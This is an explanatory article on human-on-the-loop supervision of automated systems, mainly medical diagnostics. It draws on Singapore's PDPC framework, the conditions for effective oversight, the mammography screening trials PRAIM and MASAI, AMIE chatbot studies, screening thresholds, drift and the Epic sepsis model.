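# Human-on-the-loop supervision of medical diagnosis, recommendation and navigation systems

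## What it means for a human to be on the loop

A human on the loop is a person who supervises an automated system while the system acts by itself. The system does not wait for permission. It marks a scan, ranks a list of products or recalculates a route, and the person watches it work, changes its settings when circumstances change, and steps in when something unexpected happens. Two other arrangements lie on either side of this job. With a human in the loop, the system proposes and nothing happens until a person approves. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can override the individual decision. ("Loop" is a term from control engineering, for the repeating cycle in which a controller measures, decides and acts.)

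The middle position, on the loop, is attractive because it promises to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement. People hold it under various job titles in hospitals that run diagnostic software and companies that run recommendation systems, and drivers hold it in partly automated cars.

### Singapore's three roles

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), defined the three roles, with everyday examples of each, in its voluntary guidance for companies, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presents new guidance for more autonomous AI agents as an extension of the 2020 framework.

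The doctor is in the loop. She may use AI to find possible diagnoses and treatments for a condition she does not know well, but she makes the final decision on both. The software therefore has to show her the information she needs to decide, such as the factors it used, their values and weights, and the correlations between them.

In product recommendation, the human is out of the loop. The system suggests goods based on people's demographic and behavioural profiles, some of which it may create as it runs, and no one checks the suggestions first. PDPC puts an airline's automatic scheduling in the same class. One model forecasts demand and disruptions, and a second program schedules the flights accordingly.

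Of the three kinds of system, only GPS route guidance is on the loop, which PDPC also calls "over the loop". The system plans a way from A to B and offers several routes. The driver can change the parameters during the trip, for instance because of unforeseen congestion, without reprogramming anything. More generally, a person on the loop monitors or supervises the system and can take over when something unexpected or undesirable happens, including a failure of the model.

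The GPS example only partly fits human-on-the-loop supervision. Before departure, the driver chooses among proposed routes, which is being in the loop by PDPC's own definitions. The driver begins supervising only after setting off, when the system recalculates the route and the driver accepts the new route, corrects it or ignores it. The system also automates only the choice of roads, since the driver does all of the driving.

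Research on driving uses the same words differently. The definitions in Merat (2019) depend on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how closely the driver monitors the situation, while those from Singapore's PDPC depend on who has final authority over a decision. The driving definitions grew out of working-group meetings across Europe, North America and Japan. An attentive driver who steers the car while following GPS directions is on the loop under the PDPC definitions but in the loop under those in Merat (2019).

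PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations*, a one-page summary for businesses, places the three roles on a scale of human involvement from low to high, with route guidance in the middle. The scale roughly reflects how many decisions a person handles, but it is a poor guide to how hard the job is. A supervisor may do nothing for hours and then have seconds to act, while someone who approves every case gets constant practice.

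### Harm, probability and volume

PDPC offers a matrix for choosing the human's role. Its axes are the probability that a decision harms the individual or organisation concerned and the severity of that harm, each rated low or high, which gives four cells. What counts as harm varies by industry, so a hospital has different things to consider in a wrong diagnosis than a clothing shop does in a wrong suggestion.

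PDPC's worked example is an online shop that wants to fully automate its food recommendations. The severity of harm from a bad suggestion is low, whatever its probability, because the customer still decides whether to buy. PDPC therefore advises leaving the human out of the loop and reviewing that choice regularly.

Besides the matrix, a company may consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether human involvement is feasible. PDPC notes that requiring approval would be unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. For safety-critical systems, it advises that a person should be able to take control, with enough information from the system to make meaningful decisions, and that there should be a safe way to shut the system down where human control is impossible.

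Grab, a Singapore company that offers ride-hailing, food delivery and payments, considered the volume of decisions when choosing how to supervise its trip-allocation software. The software makes over 5,000 allocations every minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, Grab would need more than 800 reviewers working at all times. Grab also judged that a poor allocation carries little or no risk to life, so it left the human out of the loop while continuously reviewing the model.

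The volume of decisions means that nobody can approve each one, but it doesn't mean the system is safe to leave alone. When decisions are too fast for approval and errors can kill, the remaining options are to put a human on the loop or not use the system. The speed that rules out approval also leaves the supervisor less time to intervene.

A high volume of decisions also distorts the matrix. At 5,000 allocations a minute around the clock, an error with a one-in-a-million chance per trip would occur about seven times a day. Some harms arise only from many decisions together. PDPC gives the example of a stock recommendation algorithm. If enough people follow the same advice at once, the market becomes more volatile, although each piece of advice looks harmless. A company that scores the severity of each recommendation separately will miss this harm.

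### The same system at two levels

Whether a human is on the loop or out of it depends on whether we consider a single decision or the whole system. Nobody at an online shop approves each recommendation, so humans are out of the loop for individual recommendations. But staff monitor the ranking system, change its settings and withdraw versions that perform badly, so they are on the loop for the system as a whole. Grab's continuous review also puts humans on the loop at the system level, although PDPC classifies the case as "out of the loop".

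One of PDPC's cases explicitly uses two labels, human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop. Suade Labs sells software that helps financial institutions produce the reports that regulators require. A person stays in the loop for the outputs because mistakes are expensive and the results take expert knowledge to interpret. By default, Suade tunes the model to err towards false positives (flagging something that is not there) rather than false negatives (missing something that is). Some customers told Suade they wanted the opposite, so it keeps a human over the loop to adjust that balance.

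*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls the two levels real-time oversight and systemic oversight. Real-time oversight means watching the task as it happens and halting, modifying or overriding single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight means watching many cases, often over days or weeks, and then recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system to prevent future harm. The paper adds a compliance layer, in which officers enforce rules and contracts.

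In their radiology example, software looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report provides real-time oversight. A clinical safety officer who tracks false alarms and missed findings over time provides systemic oversight, as does a committee that restricts the software to certain groups of patients. The radiologist and the safety officer need reports from each other. The radiologist cannot tell from one missed bleed whether the software has made an isolated mistake or has started to drift (lose accuracy as patients or equipment change). The safety officer can detect drift, but too late to help the patients whose scans revealed it.

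The layers describe roles, and one person may fill several. Having two people in one role is more troublesome. Gaube and colleagues wrote out the duties in a hiring system and found two designated overseers, with a risk that neither would take responsibility. Their scheme came out of an expert seminar in 2025. They have tried it on four written cases, but not in a working hospital or control room, so it is better evidence of which roles exist than of how well people perform them.

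### Four acts

The job of supervising a partly autonomous machine is older than machine learning. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people could operate remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms with varying degrees of automation, particularly through "human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems". Under supervisory control, a machine with sensors, actuators and a computer makes its own decisions for short periods and in restricted conditions. A person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it.

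An experimental arm at MIT in those years shows the arrangement at its simplest. It could unscrew a nut by turning it, pulling, and checking the resistance. If the force exceeded a level that the operator had set with a dial, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. The operator could regain control at once by pulling a control stick or pressing a stop button. Even in this simple system, the designers had to add a separate transition step because the operator's controller and the arm might be in different positions at the moment of takeover.

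*Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) gives examples of supervisory jobs in nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and patient monitoring. A supervisor does four things in all these settings, and distinguishing them avoids much confusion about what "human oversight" means in a given case.

| Act | Diagnosis | Recommendation | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A safety officer tracks missed findings | An engineer tracks complaints and sales | A driver compares the route with the road |
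| Changing an operating parameter | A hospital lowers the score at which software flags a scan | An engineer gives recent items more weight | A driver tells the system to avoid toll roads |
| Overriding one output | A radiologist corrects one report | A member of staff removes one item | A driver ignores one instruction to turn |
| Taking over or stopping | A clinical lead suspends the software and radiologists read unaided | Staff switch to a fixed list of best-sellers | A driver navigates by road signs |

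An operating parameter is a setting that people can change while the system runs, without retraining or reprogramming it. Changing a parameter affects every later case, including the kinds of cases the system was already getting right. An override corrects only one case and leaves the cause of the error in place, so the next similar case may go wrong in the same way.

Air traffic controllers use these acts in combination. According to Gaube and colleagues, a controller who receives a computed solution to a possible collision can accept it, modify its parameters, reject it and use her own judgement, or check with pilots and colleagues first. If the risk is high enough, she can disable a function and go back to manual procedures. She cannot halt the task, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Many control organisations therefore keep a basic backup system with just enough capacity to land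 all the aircraft.

Stopping a system and taking over from it are different, though both end the system's control. A shop can switch off its recommendations and lose some sales. A person with type 1 diabetes who suspends an automated insulin pump still needs insulin, so somebody has to dose it by hand.

Researchers disagree on whether the definition of oversight should include monitoring. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe oversight as supervision, typically with authority to intervene during operation, reverse faulty decisions or adjust parameters. They treat the monitoring of system performance and engineering decisions as separate duties. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, count monitoring as one of two fundamental processes and include retraining as an intervention. The broader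 definition suits recommendation systems better, because the narrower one would exclude much of the work that keeps a ranking system working properly.

### Handover, error detection, synergy

Supervision can aim at more or less. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it can reduce harm, in order of difficulty.

The least demanding form of on-the-loop supervision is handover, in which the supervisor takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Even handover requires situation awareness, meaning the supervisor understands what is going on well enough to take control safely.

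Error detection requires the supervisor to recognise when the system is behaving inadequately and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether this supervisor can detect it, and whether the available intervention works.

The most ambitious aim is synergy, in which the supervisor and the system together outperform either one alone. This requires the supervisor to override the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. A supervisor who catches every error but also "corrects" many good outputs can make the results worse. Synergy is an awkward aim in medical diagnosis because, according to critics of human oversight cited by Sterz and colleagues, developers build many diagnostic systems to improve on human experts, and organisations then appoint those same experts to correct them.

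Much disappointment with oversight probably comes from confusing these aims. An organisation may promise synergy but design its system for handover, and train its staff for neither. A driver who can take the wheel after an alarm has shown that she can handle a handover, but this is little evidence that she would notice a wrong decision when no alarm sounds.

### What the supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions, and they hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if all four are met.

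The supervisor must first have causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much is enough depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that staff can disregard an output and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for measures that give the supervisor no causal power, such as a broken stop button or a procedure in which nobody acts on the supervisor's objections.

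Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into three steps, each of which can fail separately. The relevant sign has to be available in time, the supervisor has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Monitoring fails at the first step if a warning is hidden in a log file, and at the third if a tired operator sees the warning but takes it for another false alarm.

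Self-control means that the supervisor can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Seizures and severe lack of sleep remove it, and the job itself can too. Sterz and colleagues regard oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles as ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. On this view, the fault lies in how the work is designed rather than in the worker's character.

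Finally, the supervisor needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An extreme failure would be a racist who oversees admissions and overturns good rankings for applicants of colour. Ordinary pressures can also interfere, as when a supervisor who must file a report after each override lets a doubtful output pass to avoid explaining herself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the same four conditions and adds ideas from research on work design. It argues that a motivating job makes fitting intentions more likely, although no interface can exclude bad ones.

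Time pressure can keep a supervisor from meeting two of the conditions at once. With only a few seconds to react to a warning, she may not learn enough to choose well. If the override is available for only a split second, she may be unable to press the button and so lack causal power in practice.

On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions of moral responsibility, so the list can also be used to test whether blaming a supervisor is fair. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. This result describes how overseers feel and doesn't show what they could have prevented.

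The four conditions don't specify how much causal power is "sufficient" or which intentions are "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is deliberate, because a factory and an admissions office need different amounts, and that effectiveness comes in degrees. That is reasonable for a definition, but it is not enough to establish that a particular arrangement is effective. Someone still has to measure whether the supervisor can do what the role requires with the display and time available. This matters more now that the European Union's AI Act makes oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty.

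### Three kinds of unexpected event

The same supervisor can meet all four conditions for one kind of problem and fail them for another, so it is useful to distinguish problems by how they become known.

Supervision is easiest when the system detects that it has reached its limit and requests help. PDPC recommends models that detect when a case contains variables they have not encountered before and flag these to a person. Similarly, a driverless car may stop at a blocked lane and contact a remote adviser. The request shows the supervisor when to look and often where, but the supervisor must still understand the situation and respond in time.

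Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical version of this, known as conformal prediction. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people choose more accurately from this short list than from all the options.

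The second kind is a visible failure, such as a blank screen, a dropped connection or frozen route guidance. Nobody has asked for help, but an attentive supervisor can hardly miss the problem. The difficulty is whether she can take over quickly enough and, if she does not, whether the system can reach a safe fallback state, such as stopping at the roadside.

The third kind is the silent error, in which the system is wrong and shows no sign of it. The conformal method allows such errors. At a setting of 95%, up to one set in twenty may lack the right answer, and when such a set contains a single wrong answer, the system acts on it without alerting anyone. Gaube and colleagues mention other examples. A collision-avoidance program can resolve one conflict between aircraft and create another. Interview software can transcribe applicants with weaker English less accurately and then give them lower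 scores, in the same format and with the same apparent precision as everyone else's. A glucose sensor can give a falsely low reading because the wearer is lying on it, and the pump may respond as though the reading were correct.

Handover does not protect against a silent error, because nothing triggers it. The supervisor has to suspect the error herself, using a second source of information or her knowledge of what the answer should be. The person wearing the insulin pump can compare the reading with how she feels, but only while she is awake.

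Whether a fault is a silent error or a visible failure depends partly on what the system checks. A pressure alarm on an insulin pump, for example, makes a blocked tube a visible failure instead of a silent error. Designers can make more silent faults visible by adding checks, but these also produce some false alarms, and each false alarm makes the next true one easier to dismiss.

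## Supervising diagnostic systems and setting their thresholds

How clinicians supervise a diagnostic system depends on which cases still reach them. Breast screening provides examples of most of these arrangements, because it involves very large numbers of similar images, nearly all of them normal. In Europe, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently. Software can help those two readers, replace one of them for some scans, or replace both. In screening for diabetic eye disease, software issues the result by itself.

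| Arrangement | Who looks at the case | Position of the human | What a clinician can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software beside the reader | Two radiologists, as before | In the loop | Every tag and alert |
| Software chooses one reader or two | At least one radiologist | In the loop for the diagnosis; on the loop for the choice, if staff can add a reader | The finding on any scan |
| Software clears normal scans unread | Radiologists see only the rest | Out of the loop for a cleared scan; on the loop for the system | Nothing on a cleared scan, unless someone reopens it |
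| Autonomous retinal screening | An eye specialist, after a referral | Out of the loop for the result | A referral, by examining the patient; a negative result, only by referring her anyway |

### Software beside the reader

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists still read every scan. The software, Vara MG, gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and acts only on the lowest and highest scores. It tags the least suspicious scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious, the radiologist first reads the scan without help. If she calls it normal, a "safety net" alert appears with the suspect area marked, and she has to accept or reject it.

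Here the software checks the radiologist's reading, and the radiologist makes the final decision. The alert is deliberately delayed because clinicians who see wrong AI advice tend to follow it. In the AI-supported group of 260,739 women, 3,959 scans scored above the safety-net threshold, and the alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, which gives busy radiologists good reason to take each alert seriously. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and learning how often they were right will take two to three years of follow-up.

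The "normal" tag is riskier for the radiologist's attention because she sees it before she reads the scan. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan and 30 seconds on a scan with neither tag nor alert. In the AI-supported group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where both readers reported without the software, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software had scored as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. The lower rate may mean that the tag makes readers less watchful, but these are raw counts of rare events, and the scans in the two groups were not alike. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may exploit automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output over contrary evidence), though they see a benefit in fewer false alarms.

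The two groups were not alike because radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the software. Some read the tagged scans in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to their old viewer, which had a better zoom function, for the harder ones. This left the AI-supported group with more of the easy cases, so Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to comparable scans. In that analysis, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, though that difference could be due to chance. Many checks supported the correction, but the study is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The company that sells Vara MG also took part in the research.

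### One radiologist or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two.

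The software decides how many radiologists read each scan, without anyone approving each decision. Radiologists still make the diagnosis. A radiologist reading alone can recall a woman whatever her score, but no longer has a colleague who might notice what the first reading missed.

In the trial's early results, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and AI support cut their reading by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. False positives did not rise significantly. A higher detection rate doesn't by itself prove that screening has improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next round.

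Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93 and describes the finding as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is a stronger claim than the trial supports. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate might be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI support. The trial's design allowed the researchers to call AI support "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer large, invasive and aggressive interval cancers with AI support, but they report those counts only descriptively.

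With AI support, sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and another 1.55 appeared later as interval cancers, so it caught 6.4 of every 7.95, or about 80%. If radiologists had still found only 5.0 per 1,000, the drop in interval cancers alone would have raised sensitivity to about 76%. Well over half the improvement therefore came from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these would have surfaced at the next round or later and some perhaps never, but two years of follow-up cannot distinguish the two groups.

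MASAI is the best evidence available for deciding whether to adopt this arrangement. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. But the trial tested the software, the allocation rule and the radiologists together, so its results do not show how often a radiologist reading alone caught a cancer that the software had scored as low risk.

### Clearing scans unread

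The next step after using software to halve the number of readers for a low-risk scan is to remove them altogether. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this with the PRAIM data by assuming that no radiologist read the scans the software tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. The estimated detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the estimated recall rate was 15% lower.

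In the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Clearing those scans unread would have spared 1,885 women a needless recall but missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers found in the group. Both figures are based on the radiologists' recall decisions, so they exclude any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed.

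No one in PRAIM worked this way. If they had, the supervisor's job would have been quite different, because a radiologist cannot override a result she never sees. Only people who can change the threshold, audit a sample of cleared scans, or switch the function off would remain on the loop.

### Screening without a specialist

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not treated in time. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for it without a specialist interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to use, the staff retake them or refer the patient.

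In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The system's sensitivity was about 87% and its specificity about 91%, measured against specialist readings of more extensive images.

False positives get much more supervision than false negatives. A specialist examines every patient the system refers, and so discovers the false positives. About one in eight people with the disease gets a false negative, and the test does not send them to a specialist. The clinic's doctor can still refer a patient who complains of blurred vision, but early retinopathy often has no symptoms. In practice, the remedy for a false negative is the next annual test, which the patient may not attend.

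This may still be worthwhile, since many people with diabetes have no regular eye examination. Comparing the system with a specialist who examines everyone would be unfair where no such specialist exists. But the clinic should not describe its doctor as supervising the results, because she has no independent information about most of them.

### Reviewing a conversation after it has ended

When software interviews patients, supervision happens at other points in the process. Google's AMIE, a system built on a large language model, questions patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a restricted version, g-AMIE, which takes the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. A second program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.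 After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient containing a diagnosis and a plan. A primary care physician reads both drafts alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up.

The physician is in the loop for the diagnosis, because the patient doesn't receive it until the physician signs it. No human supervises the interview, so if g-AMIE fails to ask about an important symptom, the physician can discover this only from the transcript, after the patient has gone. On average, g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each case, more than either group of human interviewers in the study. However, the lists were deliberately long, and a good clinician would not ask about everything on them.

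Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran with g-AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians did not know who had conducted the interview. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios.

But their edits seldom improved the diagnosis. Independent physicians compared the notes before and after editing and found that edits to g-AMIE's notes improved the list of diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made it worse in about 22%. The early-career physicians' first drafts were weaker, and edits improved their lists in 20% of scenarios. The reviewers reliably corrected invented or misreported facts. Such errors could affect the diagnosis, as when g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then described an inflamed gallbladder as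 unlikely. So the reviewers were better at checking the draft against the transcript than at improving its medical reasoning.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The reviewers could not question the patient through the software, as they naturally would in a doubtful case, and they and the independent physicians may have had different ideas of what a note is for. Still, the result is disappointing for anyone who expects a physician's sign-off to make a diagnosis more accurate. Reviewing took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but g-AMIE's notes were long and the reviewers found the work mentally tiring.

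Some arrangements fall between reviewing afterwards and watching throughout. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot run by the health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation.

### A physician watching live

A later trial of AMIE put physicians fully on the loop. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses without waiting for approval. A physician watched each conversation by screen-sharing. She was to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if she saw immediate danger to anyone, serious distress from the chat or potential clinical harm. Afterwards she spoke with the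 patient and corrected any errors.

The supervisors stopped none of the conversations but stepped in with remarks three times. The physician once asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and once corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. The count differs in the version published in *The Lancet*. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (a false statement by the system) and clinical clarifications in five cases.

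Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The result also doesn't show whether the supervisors would notice an error, since no one planted one. The clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two patients revealed one of these grounds for exclusion only during the chat, because the complaint recorded for their appointment was not what they wanted to discuss, and the study had to exclude them then.

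The physicians who later saw the patients were a second, less reliable check. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment, so they could not have corrected any errors in it by then.

Assigning one physician to each conversation saves no physician time. The trial was a first safety test, and how far supervision can be reduced remains an open question. Google has announced a larger randomised study with Included Health, a virtual care company, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, but has yet to report results. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 adults one of three chatbots to help them prepare for an appointment. Clinicians rated the conversations, but the study compared the chatbots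 rather than ways of supervising them.

### What a threshold costs

Each of the screening arrangements depends heavily on a threshold, which determines what action follows from the software's score. Staff cannot supervise every cleared scan, but they can decide how suspicious a scan must be before a person looks at it.

Suppose a programme has 10,000 scans, of which 60 show cancer (the figures are invented). At a cautious threshold, the software clears 6,000 scans without a human reading them, including 2 that show cancer. At a bolder threshold, it clears 8,000, including 5 that show cancer.

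| | Cautious threshold | Bolder threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans cleared unread | 6,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Cancers among them | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Scans left to read | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cancers left to find | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| Scans cleared per cancer missed | 3,000 | 1,600 | 667 |

Moving to the bolder threshold saves 2,000 readings and misses 3 more cancers, which is 667 readings saved per additional missed cancer. That ratio is the one that matters for the decision. A manager who looks only at the bolder threshold's average, 1,600 cleared scans per missed cancer, will think the trade-off is more than twice as favourable as it is. The average includes the easy first 6,000 scans. The extra 2,000 are more suspicious, and cancer is four and a half times as common among them as among the first 6,000.

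PRAIM radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal. At that speed, 667 readings take one radiologist a little over seven hours, or about fourteen and a half hours in total if two radiologists each read every scan. Most people would probably refuse the bolder threshold if it saved only that much time. A programme with a backlog of several months might accept it if the time saved lets it diagnose other women sooner.

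The figure of 3 missed cancers is also a worst case, because radiologists might not have found all three. Standard double reading in MASAI caught 73.8% of cancers. If that rate applied here, reading the extra 2,000 scans would find about 2.2 cancers, or roughly one per 900 scans. The actual number of scans per cancer found is likely to be higher, because cancers that score low are presumably hard for people to see too.

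In a real hospital, nobody knows the 2 and the 5, because once the software clears scans without anyone reading them, the hospital doesn't find out what they contained. The people who set the threshold therefore need older scans from women whose later health they know. Vara's thresholds were chosen from such data so that, on average, the software would tag 60% of scans as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. The software uses separate models for the two jobs, one tuned to miss very few cancers and the other to raise very few false alarms.

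### Who may change the threshold

The manufacturer usually sets the threshold and tests the product with it. Some products let a hospital choose among several settings, and a committee of clinicians should then choose the setting and record its reasons. A hospital that uses a setting outside the permitted ones is using a device that no one has validated. The regulator decides which products may be sold and for what use, and can order them off the market, but it doesn't adjust them for individual hospitals.

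In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its makers may want to improve several times a year. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

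The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, including which data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

For example, a plan might let a manufacturer adjust a threshold for a new model of scanner, provided that sensitivity stays above a stated level on scans the software has never processed. If the new version passes this test, the manufacturer can release it without another application; otherwise, hospitals keep the old version. The plan cannot change what the device is for, so an update could not turn software that the FDA authorised to flag scans for a radiologist into software that clears scans no radiologist has read.

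Such a plan controls what the manufacturer does, but clinicians who use the software also have to adapt. During PRAIM, Vara MG went through ten updates, three of which changed the AI models. After an update, a radiologist's knowledge of which kinds of shadow usually trigger false alarms may no longer apply. The radiologist needs to know when the change was made and what it affected, and the safety officer needs separate records for each version.

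### Detecting drift

A threshold can become wrong over time even if no one changes it. A new scanner may produce slightly brighter images, so that the same score no longer corresponds to the same risk. The safety officer can have help watching for this drift. Gaube and colleagues describe software that records diagnoses for audit and flags possible errors, and a compliance officer who can use reports from patients to require retraining.

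Supervisors can detect a change fastest by tracking the share of scans the software clears, because they don't have to wait for diagnoses. If the software normally clears 60% of scans, chance alone should rarely move that share by more than one percentage point in a batch of 10,000, so a fall to 55% would stand out. But the cause may be harmless. In PRAIM, the software tagged 59.4% of scans as normal in one group and 53.3% in the other, only because of how radiologists had chosen which scans to read with it. The share can also hold steady while the software clears the wrong scans.

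To find out whether the software is missing cancers, somebody has to re-read scans that it cleared, which is slow. Suppose that performance at the cautious threshold worsens from one missed cancer per 3,000 cleared scans to one per 1,000. A hospital that clears 6,000 scans a month and re-reads 5% of them checks 300. Even if the auditors never overlook a cancer, they have only about a one in four chance of finding one in the first month. For a 95% chance, they would need to re-read about 3,000 scans, which would take ten months. Counting interval cancers is more accurate, but they take up to two years to appear.

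A sensible plan therefore uses the quick, ambiguous signals to decide when to investigate further, and specifies in advance who may suspend the tool and what result would lead them to do so. It also needs a fallback for when the tool is suspended. In the MASAI trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. A department that had reduced its staff to match would need about 79% more reading capacity to return to double reading immediately, even if its radiologists had lost none of their skill.

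### The sepsis alert

A widely used sepsis alert shows what happens when a poorly set threshold is combined with drift. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that continually scored patients' risk of sepsis and alerted staff when a score exceeded a threshold.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

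Changing a model's threshold can trade one kind of error for another, but it can't make the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, so a different threshold would not have fixed the sepsis model. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but produced even more alerts, and a higher one would have done the reverse. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

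By then, drift had also affected the Michigan hospital's model. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the hospital switched off the alerts because its mix of patients had changed and the model was producing false alarms, as Finlayson and colleagues describe in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Nurses and doctors notice false alarms, but they would have taken longer to discover the problem if the model had stopped issuing alerts instead.

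Epic replaced the model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis and the data the model used, and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. Local training should make the scores fit each hospital better, but it also makes results from one hospital less informative about how the model performs at another, so each has to do more of its own monitoring.

### When the patient is the supervisor

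Automated insulin delivery comes closest of any medical system to the ordinary picture of a human on the loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. The wearer supervises these adjustments without approving them, and can change the settings while the system runs.

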